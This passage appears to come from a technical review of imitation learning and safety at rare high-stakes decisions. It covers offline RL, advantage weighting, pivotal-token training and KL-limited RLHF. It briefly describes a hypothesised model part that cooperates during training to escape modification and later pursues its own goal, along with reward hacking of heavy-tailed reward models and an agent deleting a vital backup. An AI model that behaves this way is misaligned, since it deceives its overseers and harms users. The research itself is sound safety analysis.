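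Even models that pass the same stopping rule can behave differently at dangerous moments. Codevilla and colleagues trained two driving policies that differed only in their random seed. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other crashed less but kept stopping when there was no danger and ran out of time more often.

Developers can avoid this by reporting the loss separately for the contexts they care about. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found sudden improvements hidden by the average when they split a language model's loss by groups of examples. In the driving experiment with speed in the input, the error at moments of change was a better guide to driving performance than the average error, because both policies with smaller errors at those moments completed more drives than the ordinary policy with a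 history. Developers can also run the model on the full task, as Codevilla and colleagues did in their final tests. Both approaches require knowing beforehand which situations to include, and there must be enough full-task tests for a rare situation to occur.

### Errors at decisions with known stakes

None of these studies measures the stakes of decisions independently of the model's errors and then compares its fit at high-stakes and low-stakes decisions. Wen and colleagues define moments of change as those where a copying policy makes mistakes, so, unsurprisingly, another policy that tends to copy also does badly there. They did not measure how much the outcome depends on each moment, and some changes, such as small steering corrections, hardly matter compared with braking for a pedestrian.

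In the path-finding task, the stakes are known by design, since choosing the wrong path always leads to failure. But a wrong node later in the path also makes the answer wrong, so the first step has the same stakes as the later ones, although it is harder. The sampling experiments on cliff tokens measured effects on the outcome independently of loss, but they used text the model had written rather than a demonstrator's text.

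A direct test could use a simulator. Researchers would try each available action at many points in the demonstrations, record how much the outcomes differ, and use those differences to list the high-stakes decisions before training any imitator. They would then compare the imitator's excess loss on those decisions with its excess loss on low-stakes decisions that are equally frequent and equally hard to recognise. Log loss has no term for consequences, so the two losses should be similar. A large difference would mean that high-stakes decisions tend to have some other property that makes them hard to learn, such as a sudden change in what the demonstrator does.

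## Using consequences to weight or replace the imitation loss

Log loss does not account for consequences, so a developer who wants a model to take more care at decisive steps has to supply information about them. Some records already include outcomes, such as a robot's log of which attempts succeeded. Otherwise, the developer can estimate a step's consequences by trying alternatives, or infer from the demonstrations which actions are acceptable.

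Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of records that include rewards, without new attempts at the task. It estimates how much reward each action leads to and favours the actions with high estimates, even if the demonstrator rarely took them.

### Reward information at unimportant steps

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, ask when offline reinforcement learning does better than cloning if both get the same amount of expert data. Part of their answer depends on how many states are critical. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Let $H$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that still count when later rewards are discounted. A state is non-critical if it has a large set $G(s)$ of good-enough actions, each of which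 satisfies

$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{H},$$

while every other action falls short of the best by about $\Delta(s)$. A policy that picks from $G(s)$ at every step loses at most $\varepsilon/H$ at each of about $H$ steps, so at most about $\varepsilon$ in total.

A robot crossing a wide tunnel can head in many directions and reach the other end, but at a narrow doorway only a few directions work. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must grip it carefully. The definition depends on how many actions are good enough, whereas the best-minus-worst definition of stakes depends on how bad the worst action is. Spielberg and Azaria's driver on an empty road could always swerve into a wall, but the state is non-critical because most other actions are fine.

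Kumar and colleagues then require critical states to be rare, making up at most a share $p_c$ of any policy's steps. Their main result sets $p_c = 1/H$, or about one critical state per episode. This is a strong condition, because it must hold even for a policy that heads for the doorway and stays there. Under this condition, they show that one offline method falls short of the optimal policy by no more than cloning does, up to constant factors, and argue that the method can do better.

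The advantage comes from the non-critical states, where a method that uses rewards can quickly learn any good-enough action, while cloning reproduces whatever the demonstrator did, including occasional bad actions. Suppose an episode has 1,000 non-critical steps and the demonstrator takes a ruinous action at one in 10,000 of them. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would therefore ruin 9.5% of episodes. If the episode also has one critical step, which both methods get wrong 2% of the time, cloning fails in 11.3% of episodes and the reward-based method in about 2%.

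In the proof, the two methods do equally well at the critical states, so the result gives no reason to expect that reward information makes a model more reliable at decisive steps. It shows that when decisive steps are few, there is a lot to gain at the other steps.

The proof also assumes that the records contain every action in every state at least a minimum number of times. Records from an administrator who never deletes a vital backup would not meet this condition. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can beat cloning in the worst case if the demonstrator is optimal and the data match the conditions of use. Under those conditions, the remaining errors come from states that are missing from the data, so the data has no rewards for them either.

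They used conservative Q-learning (CQL) in their experiments, an offline method designed to keep its value estimates low. The table gives success rates on three multi-stage tasks for a robot arm, with a scripted program as the expert. The last column used records from a noisy version of that program, including failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
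|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL's results depended heavily on tuning. In eleven comparisons on expert data, which also included mazes and a robot hand, untuned CQL did worse than cloning in nine, better in one and the same in one. After Kumar and colleagues adjusted its regularisation, without running the policy on the task, it did better in eight and worse in two. For cloning, they reported the best checkpoint they found, which favoured cloning.

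These tests don't show where in an episode the gains came from, because nobody counted the critical states in the robot tasks or compared the methods at the moment of gripping. In small grid worlds, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of critical states, from a single one to a cliff edge where every step was critical. Cloning did best there when the optimal policy had generated the data under the same conditions as the test. The offline methods did much better when the starting positions differed.

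The largest gains in the table came from data that included failures. Perfect demonstrations contain little information about what happens after a mistake, so rewards add little to them.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

Developers can also keep the imitation loss and use rewards only to weight it. In advantage-weighted cloning, they estimate the advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ of each recorded action under the demonstrator's own policy and give the action a weight that grows exponentially with it. Kumar and colleagues write the resulting policy as

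$$\hat\pi^1(a\mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta H \hat A(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)},$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the cloned policy, $\eta$ sets how strongly the advantage counts, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exactly what log loss with action weights of $\exp(\eta H\hat A)$ produces, since the best policy under such weights is proportional to weight times frequency.

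The odds of one action against another change by a factor of $e^{k\Delta}$, where $k = \eta H$ and $\Delta$ is the first action's expected outcome minus the second's. Suppose an administrator deletes a vital backup one time in 100, and the expected outcome is 0.9 for deleting it and 1 for keeping it. With $k=10$, the odds of deletion shrink by a factor of $e$ and its probability falls to 0.37%. With $k=100$, the odds shrink by a factor of 22,026 and the probability falls to about one in 2.2 million.

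This corrects for a demonstrator's occasional errors, but it does little to help a model copy a demonstrator who makes none. If the administrator always keeps the backup, keeping it is the average behaviour, so that action has an advantage of zero and a weight of 1. A model that keeps the backup with probability 0.9 would then get the same correction as under ordinary log loss, however much the backup is worth.

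The same is nearly true when the administrator rarely errs. At $k=100$, the average weight of the backup decision is only 1.09 if the administrator deletes the backup one time in 100, compared with 74 if they delete it half the time. Advantage weighting emphasises consequential choices that the demonstrator makes inconsistently. To emphasise a choice that the demonstrator always gets right, a developer needs to know the value of actions the demonstrator never took, and the records do not contain it.

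The values in the formula also assume that the demonstrator acts at every later step. Kumar and colleagues show that repeating the improvement many times, recomputing the values each time, can do much better when the data come from a poor demonstrator and the task is long. Repetition lets the policy combine the good parts of different failed attempts. On seven Atari games with noisy data, they found that the single-step method did significantly worse than CQL, which repeats the improvement, even though they tuned the single-step method by playing the games.

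Filtered cloning uses outcomes more crudely, ranking whole episodes by total reward and cloning only the best ones. This throws away useful examples when the data comes from experts. It can remove the worst behaviour from data of mixed quality, but an episode that ended well may still contain a bad decision that happened to do no harm.

### Preference pairs at pivotal tokens

Language models rarely come with a record of rewards at each step, so developers estimate values from sampled continuations. Microsoft did this for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) calls a token pivotal if it sharply changes the probability of success, and describes a search that finds such tokens without testing every position.

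The search estimates the success probability before and after a stretch of text. It discards the stretch if the two estimates differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the test on each half, until only single tokens remain. In a response of 1,000 tokens where one token accounts for the whole change, the search requires estimates at about 12 positions.

The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the success probability from 50% to 90% and another in the same stretch lowers it back to 50%, the probability is the same at both ends, so the search discards both tokens. Abdin and colleagues say that it finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

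Each pivotal token then gives a single-token pair for direct preference optimisation, like those in Cliff-DPO. Given the prompt and the response up to that point, the model learns to prefer a token that raises the success probability over one that lowers it.

An example shows why Abdin and colleagues avoid training on whole responses. GPT-4o started a MATH problem with a 31% chance of solving it. Partway through, it wrote "negative", a token it had given a probability of 0.31, and its chance of success rose sharply. Soon afterwards it wrote "(a", which it had given a probability of 0.12, and its chance of success dropped again. If the whole response were used as a good example because its answer was right, training would strongly raise the probability of "(a", since the push is largest on unlikely tokens.

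Pivotal tokens are often not errors. In one algebra example, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn is as valid as cross-multiplying in one step, but Phi-4 succeeds more often with one method than the other. The search finds tokens that matter given the abilities of the model finishing the task, so the same token might make no difference to a stronger model.

The table shows some of the scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, after SFT plus pivotal-token pairs, and after SFT plus pairs of whole responses ranked by GPT-4o.

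| Benchmark | SFT | With pivotal-token pairs | With judged pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (GPT-4 as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal-token pairs raised nine of twelve scores and lowered two. But they came from different questions and different judges than the whole-response pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on single tokens. Abdin and colleagues did not test whole-response pairs built from the same questions and checked answers.

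The method is also poorly suited to rare mistakes. Its training data came only from questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. This saved computing time, because pivotal tokens are rare in other questions. If an assistant kept a vital backup 999 times in 1,000, its success rate would be far above the 80% limit, so its one failure would not enter the training data.

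### Testing a token by replacing it

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* uses a test that takes less compute and keeps ordinary log loss. It starts with correct solutions that the model generated by always choosing its most likely token. For each token, it substitutes the model's second choice and lets the model finish the solution, then does the same with the third choice. If both attempts end in a wrong answer, the token counts as critical. Fine-tuning then averages log loss over only the critical tokens.

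This test comes closer to measuring the stakes than a change in success probability does. A model that has written "3 + 4 =" is almost certain to write "7", so writing it barely changes the model's chance of success, but writing "8" instead may make the answer wrong. The test can therefore find decisive tokens that entropy and sudden drops miss.

Across the three models examined, critical tokens did not differ consistently from other tokens in probability or entropy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability was 0.905 for critical tokens and 0.904 for the others, and the average entropies were 0.196 and 0.211. Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama3.1-8B.

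The table gives average accuracy on eleven mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on solutions to school word problems. The entropy column gives results from training on the same share of tokens, but using those with the highest entropy.

| Model | Critical tokens | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
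| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.8% | 38.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 points. A looser test, which counted a token as critical if either replacement failed, scored 57.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 59.2% for the strict test. On multiple-choice medical questions, the same model improved from 46.4% to 49.8% with full fine-tuning, and by 0.9 points with a method that changes fewer parameters. The researchers tried several learning rates and batch sizes and reported the best result for each method, so small differences mean little.

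It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from identifying decisive tokens. Qwen2.5-7B scored between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method when trained only on number tokens, without any test of which tokens were decisive, though this approach did much worse on Llama3.1-8B. The test is also rough, because a continuation can fail for reasons unrelated to the replacement. If a harmless replacement still led to a wrong answer one time in five, and the failures were independent, both replacements would fail by chance at 4% of tokens, about half the share the test identified as decisive for Qwen2.5-7B.

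The method trains a model on its own correct solutions, so it cannot fix decisions where the model's first choice is wrong. To include some of those decisions, the researchers sampled up to 100 solutions to each of the 1,459 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed, and found correct ones for 1,334. They could not run the replacement test on these, so they chose the 15% of tokens whose probability had risen most during the earlier selective training. Adding this data raised the average to 59.9%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same data improved the score on the training benchmark but lowered the average by 0.4 points.

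The researchers also trained OLMo2-7B on solutions written by another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer to imitating a demonstrator. With ordinary fine-tuning, OLMo2-7B scored 4.7 points lower than when it learned from its own solutions. Training only on selected tokens of Qwen's solutions recovered 4.8 points. Plausibly, much of what a model learns from another model's text is writing style, which does not improve its answers.

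### Inferring which answers are acceptable

Consequences may also be learnable from demonstrations alone, given an assumption about how outcomes depend on answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that have many equally acceptable answers, where the demonstrator always gives one of them. For example, a proof can have millions of acceptable wordings, and a learner that minimises log loss tries to match how often the demonstrator chooses each.

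Foster and colleagues show that log loss works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class of candidates. Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumption is demanding because it means modelling how particular people choose among correct answers. They assume only that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a small class, and show that log loss can then fail completely.

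Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true rule accepts 101 of them, and a false rule accepts 100, only one of which is correct. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which picks uniformly among the answers that one rule accepts. If the demonstrator always gives the one answer that both rules accept, the false rule's policy has a log loss of $\ln 100 = 4.605$ on every example and the true rule's policy has $\ln 101 = 4.615$. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the false rule's policy, which answers correctly 1% of the time, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

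The example depends on the restriction to uniform policies. Without it, the learner would put all its probability on the recorded answer and be right. Joshi and colleagues also show a failure without the restriction. Suppose one rule accepts only answer 0, another accepts both 0 and 1, and every demonstration shows 0. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others fits the data perfectly, so no policy has a lower loss. If the true rule accepts only 0 and nearly all test questions are new, the policy is wrong on nearly all of them.

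Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate rule, starting at 1. For each new question it gives the answer with the largest total weight among the rules that accept it. Then it sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- Rules that reject the demonstrated answer drop to zero.
- Rules that accept the demonstrated answer but reject the algorithm's own answer double.
- The remaining rules keep their weight.

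The algorithm never learns whether its own answer was right. But it always chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that double never outweigh those that drop to zero, and the total weight never rises. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of rules, so $M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidate rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, voting among the rules that fit the demonstrations can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$.

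In both failures above, the algorithm picks the answer that every surviving rule accepts, which is sensible when it is unclear what matters. But it has to add up weights over all candidate rules, and there could be $2^{32N}$ of them for a reward model with $N$ 32-bit parameters. The result shows that correct demonstrations contain enough information, but it doesn't show that anyone can extract it at the scale of a language model. The mistake bound also counts all mistakes equally, so the 19 mistakes could include the one that loses the backup.

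### Collecting more examples of decisive steps

If a developer knows which contexts matter, the simplest remedy is more examples of them. The tally model, in which $m$ safe examples leave an error probability of $1/(m+2)$, shows how to divide a fixed number of examples. With frequency $f_i$ and harm $S_i$ in context $i$, the expected harm is $\sum_i f_iS_i/(m_i+2)$, and it is lowest when

$$m_i + 2 \;\propto\; \sqrt{f_i S_i}.$$

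Suppose an error in a routine choice does 1 unit of harm, and an error in a backup decision that comes up once in 10,000 commands does 10,000 units. The products $f_iS_i$ are nearly equal, so each decision should get half the examples. With 10,000 examples, natural sampling includes about one backup decision, and the expected harm is about 0.33 units per command. An even split lowers it to 0.0004.

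A developer who adds examples by recording every instance of the backup decision, whatever the demonstrator did, changes only how much weight the loss gives each context. Searching the logs for cases where an operator stopped a machine, and adding more of those, also raises the share of examples that show stopping, so the model learns to stop too often. Copying ten old examples 1,000 times gives them more weight, but a network can fit them by incidental details, such as the server's name, which would vary across new examples.

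In DAgger, the demonstrator labels contexts that the learner reaches. This addresses mistakes that lead the learner into unfamiliar situations, but it has no special effect on rare decisions. A learner that runs for 100,000 commands would face the backup decision about ten times, and each wrong choice would destroy a backup unless the learner ran in a simulator or its commands were held back. A developer with a limited budget for labels would have to set up the decisive situations on purpose.

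Kumar and colleagues describe a related approach that needs outcomes instead of labels. A developer trains a cloned policy, runs it, stores its successes and failures with their rewards, and applies offline reinforcement learning to them. Engineers have also produced informative failures through scripted exploration in robotics and by perturbing the vehicle's position in self-driving data.

Their analysis suggests how much extra coverage such data should have. They prove that the shortfall can grow with the square root of the horizon, while their bound for cloning expert data grows in proportion to the horizon. The better result requires that any state and action that the best policy visits in a share $b/H$ of its steps make up at least a share $b$ of the data. At that minimum, the data contain the rare step $H$ times as often as the best policy would meet it, whereas ordinary demonstrations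 would hardly show it.

### Weights that lose their effect

Weighting the loss may also have less effect in practice than in theory. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights change what deep networks learn early in training, but that the effect shrinks as training continues. Some kinds of regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect.

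The cause is a network that can fit every training example. Let $z$ be the margin on an example, meaning the log-odds in favour of the recorded action. For large $z$, the gradient of log loss is close to $e^{-z}$. If training gives two examples weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and brings their pushes into balance, then

$$w_1e^{-z_1} = w_2e^{-z_2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

A weight of 100 adds 4.6 to the margin, whatever the margin's size. This has much less effect when the margins have grown to 50 than when they are about 3, because the dividing line that a network draws between new cases depends on the ratio of the margins, which tends to 1 as they grow.

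Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*) attribute the problem to the exponential decay of log loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss instead falls like $1/z$, its gradient falls like $1/z^2$, and the same balance gives $z_1/z_2 = \sqrt{w_1/w_2}$. An example with weight 100 then has ten times the margin of an example with weight 1 throughout training.

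The fading matters less in some uses of imitation. A model that samples its actions still benefits from the extra 4.6, which makes the wrong action about 100 times less likely on that example. If the demonstrator acts differently in situations the model cannot tell apart, no network can fit every example, so the weights still determine the best probabilities. Stopping training early also preserves much of the effect. The effect is most likely to disappear when developers train for many passes over a small set of demonstrations, which is also when a model can most easily memorise a few weighted examples of a rare decision.

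### When the estimate of what matters is wrong

Every method above relies on an estimate of which steps or actions matter. Cloning doesn't need one, which is one of the main reasons to use it, because people often find it easier to show good behaviour than to write down a score that captures it. Errors in the score matter more when the training method allows the score to change the model's behaviour more freely.

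Suppose the estimate for the backup decision has the wrong sign. The developer's score counts freed disk space but leaves out the value of the backup, so it rates deleting 0.1 better than keeping when deleting is really 0.1 worse. The administrator still deletes one vital backup in 100. The table gives the probability of deletion that each method would learn if it reached its best solution.

| Method | Correct estimate | Wrong sign |
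|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1% | 1% |
| Log loss, context weighted by stakes | 1% | 1% |
| Advantage weighting, $k=10$ | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| Advantage weighting, $k=100$ | 0.00005% | 99.6% |
| Always take the action with the best estimate | 0% | 100% |

A context weight is immune to this error because it reflects only how much is at stake, which has no sign. The decision still counts as important, and the demonstrator's action is still the target. If the estimate missed the stakes, the decision would lose its extra weight and the model might copy it less accurately, but nothing would push the model towards deletion.

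The table also shows how accurate the estimate must be to be worth following. A policy that always follows the estimate deletes as often as the estimate is wrong, so it beats cloning only if the estimate is wrong less often than the demonstrator, here less than 1% of the time. Advantage weighting with $k=100$ has almost the same threshold. With $k=10$, it beats cloning as long as the estimate has the wrong sign less than about 27% of the time. The more reliable the demonstrator, the more accurate an estimate must be before a developer should let it override the demonstrator's choices.

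Outcome estimates are likely to be worst for rare disasters. If deleting a file causes harm one time in 1,000, there is a 94% chance that none of 64 sampled continuations will show harm. Searching over many actions adds to the problem because it tends to pick actions whose outcomes are overestimated. If 100 actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.25 too high on average.

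Phi-4 may have been trained partly on a score that rewards the wrong thing. Preference pairs based on GPT-4o's ratings of accuracy, style and detail raised the score on ArenaHard, which also uses a GPT-4 judge, by 13 points but lowered the DROP reading score by 11. Abdin and colleagues think the DROP figure underrates the model, so the decline may partly reflect the format of its answers. Pivotal-token pairs, which relied on checkable answers, raised both scores.

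There is a strong case for optimising reward directly where outcomes are easy to check. Direct optimisation makes fuller use of failed attempts than single-step advantage weighting, which uses them only to improve the demonstrator's policy once. In the robot tasks, CQL succeeded in 90% of close-open-grasp attempts after training on noisy data that included failures, compared with 17% for cloning an expert. Direct optimisation can also find good actions that no demonstrator took. Weighted imitation can support an action the demonstrator never took in a given context only by generalising from other contexts, because the weights apply only to recorded actions.

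That limit is also the reason to use weighting. If the administrator never deletes a vital backup, advantage weighting will not teach deletion, even at $k=100$ and with an advantage estimate of the wrong sign, while a method that follows only the estimate will always delete. Weighting contexts is safer still, but it requires better data, because the demonstrator must already act well at the decisive step.

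Conservative offline methods fall between the two. The one that Kumar and colleagues analyse subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated reward, and the penalty shrinks as the action appears more often in that state. The method therefore relies on an outcome estimate only as far as the records support it. In a rare context where the records contain only the demonstrator's safe choice, untried actions carry the largest penalty, so the method will usually choose the action that cloning would have taught.

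## What close average imitation can and cannot guarantee about safety

If a demonstrator never causes a disaster, a close copy should hardly ever cause one either. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human.

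Most of their paper answers six arguments to the contrary. Two of these describe a model that predicts human behaviour well throughout training but departs from it on a rare later occasion, when average log loss would give no warning. In one, based on work by Hubinger and colleagues (2019), the model contains a goal-directed part that cooperates during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part does nothing useful except approve the output of another part, which predicts what a human would do. Further training should therefore replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

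Krueger (2019) worried that a learner might adopt the rule "achieve X optimally" because it may be simpler than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that even very careful human work looks nothing like a plan to seize all available resources. A model that explains most of the data as human behaviour and a few contexts as optimal planning would also be more complicated than one that expects human behaviour everywhere.

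The safety argument from close imitation works best for disasters that require many actions no human would take. If a disaster takes 100 such actions and the imitator independently takes each with 1% probability, the chance of the whole sequence is $10^{-200}$. Deleting a backup takes one command, so the argument is much weaker there. It is also weaker if one unusual action makes the next more likely, because the chance of the whole sequence could then be close to the chance of its first step.

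### From excess loss to the chance of an event

Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator causes some event during an episode, and $q$ the probability that the model does. Sorting episodes by whether the event happens can only reduce the KL divergence, so the excess loss per episode, $K$, satisfies

$$K \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the demonstrator never causes the event, this becomes $q \le 1-e^{-K}$, the same limit as for the chance of a departure. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, the model could cause the event in up to 1% of episodes. The limit is almost the same if the demonstrator causes it once in a billion episodes.

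The KL divergence from the model to the demonstrator, which swaps $p$ and $q$ in the formula, is stricter. If it is 0.01 nats and the demonstrator causes the event once in a billion episodes, the model can cause it in at most 0.08% of episodes. If the demonstrator never causes it, neither does the model. But measuring this divergence requires the demonstrator's probabilities for the model's actions, which recorded demonstrations may not include.

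### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

A learner can get closer to the stricter guarantee if it can consult the demonstrator. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts with a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights as it sees what the demonstrator does. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any candidate with substantial weight. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

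Suppose two candidates remain. One always keeps the backup, and the other keeps it 90% of the time and deletes it 10% of the time. The lowest probability either candidate gives is 90% for keeping and zero for deleting, so the imitator keeps the backup 90% of the time, asks the other 10%, and never deletes it on its own initiative.

Let $w$ be the starting weight of the demonstrator's true policy and $\alpha$ the cut-off for taking a candidate policy seriously. The true policy stays among the serious candidates forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, except through its requests for help. Asking for help in a share $\theta$ of cases can raise an action's probability to at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's. An event the demonstrator would never cause therefore stays impossible.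 For an event the demonstrator might cause, these factors multiply over many steps, so the guarantee becomes much weaker.

In a small simulation, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. If all candidates start with equal weight, the paper's formula limits the chance of a bad event in this simulation only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is below about $e^{-6\times 10^{19}}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they may have missed stronger results.

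The imitator keeps learning in use, so new situations need not resemble its training data. However, the true policy must be among its candidates, the demonstrator must be available to answer, and the environment must react to an action the same way whoever takes it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that any computer model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. Ordinary behaviour cloning has no step for asking the demonstrator, so its safety depends on the total excess loss and on whether situations in use resemble the training data.

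### Many decisions and very large harms

Suppose a developer reduces the excess loss to one millionth of a nat per session, and the demonstrator never takes a certain ruinous action. The model then takes that action in at most one session in a million. With a billion sessions a day, this allows up to 1,000 ruinous actions a day on average. If each action causes a billion units of harm, the expected harm can reach 1,000 units per session.

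The same excess loss could come entirely from a context that arises once in a million sessions. The excess loss in that context would be 1 nat, which allows the model to take the ruinous action there 63% of the time. An attacker who learned how to create the context could succeed in 63% of attempts, with no change in the average loss on ordinary sessions.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes settings, in which any small group of decisions matters little, from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, good average performance is enough if someone keeps checking the model and retraining it. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, each mistake does 1 unit of harm, and the developer notices after 10,000 decisions, the total harm before the correction is about 100 units. If a single mistake does a million units of harm and nobody can undo it, checking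 the model's average performance and retraining it afterward is too late to prevent that harm.

Safeguards can move a decision from a high-stakes setting to a low-stakes one. Deleting a backup is high-stakes if it takes effect immediately, but much less serious if the storage provider keeps deleted files for a month. In the PocketOS incident, there wasn't even a confirmation step.

Guarantees that assume a maximum harm do not fully cover high-stakes settings. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that people keep devastating events very rare, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should usually cause more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%. If a bound on the average loss assumes the same maximum harm for both increases, it weights them almost equally.

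### Heavy-tailed rewards under a KL limit

Developers often use an imitator as the starting point for further optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually penalise the KL divergence from the new policy to the original, or base, policy to keep the model from drifting into behaviour where the reward model is unreliable.

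*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward, which it models as the sum of the true value and an error. If the reward under the base policy has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

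Their proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and when $t$ is large the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

The table works this out for $c=10$, with one tail that falls as $t^{-3}$ and another that falls as $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ after the change | KL divergence, tail $t^{-3}$ | KL divergence, tail $e^{-t}$ |
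|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the optimiser can gain the same average reward at ever smaller KL divergence by seeking rarer and more extreme outputs, whereas with the exponential tail the divergence stays at about 10 nats. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the high average reward brings no benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that when the true value has a light tail, it can rise no higher than under the base policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, the optimal policy achieves higher true value as the KL penalty weakens, and this gain is unlimited if the true value is unbounded.

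The construction also applies to harm. If harm under a trusted policy is heavy-tailed, another policy can be within any chosen KL distance of the trusted one and still cause arbitrarily large expected harm. The square-root bound on outcomes rules this out only because it assumes a finite range.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed rewards. They used up to 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model. Most of the results suggested light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for unusual texts with high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, and light-tailed rewards do not prove that the errors in those rewards are light-tailed.

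The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist within the limit, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the usual training penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow. Capping the reward prevents the failure but can create another. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a large one.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true performance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors were not independent of true value in those experiments, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

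### Why a limit relative to the imitator is weaker than one relative to the demonstrator

A second problem remains even with a maximum reward, because the KL limit applies to the distance from the imitator, whereas the developer trusts the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that two policies can both be close to the imitator while the distance from one to the other is infinite.

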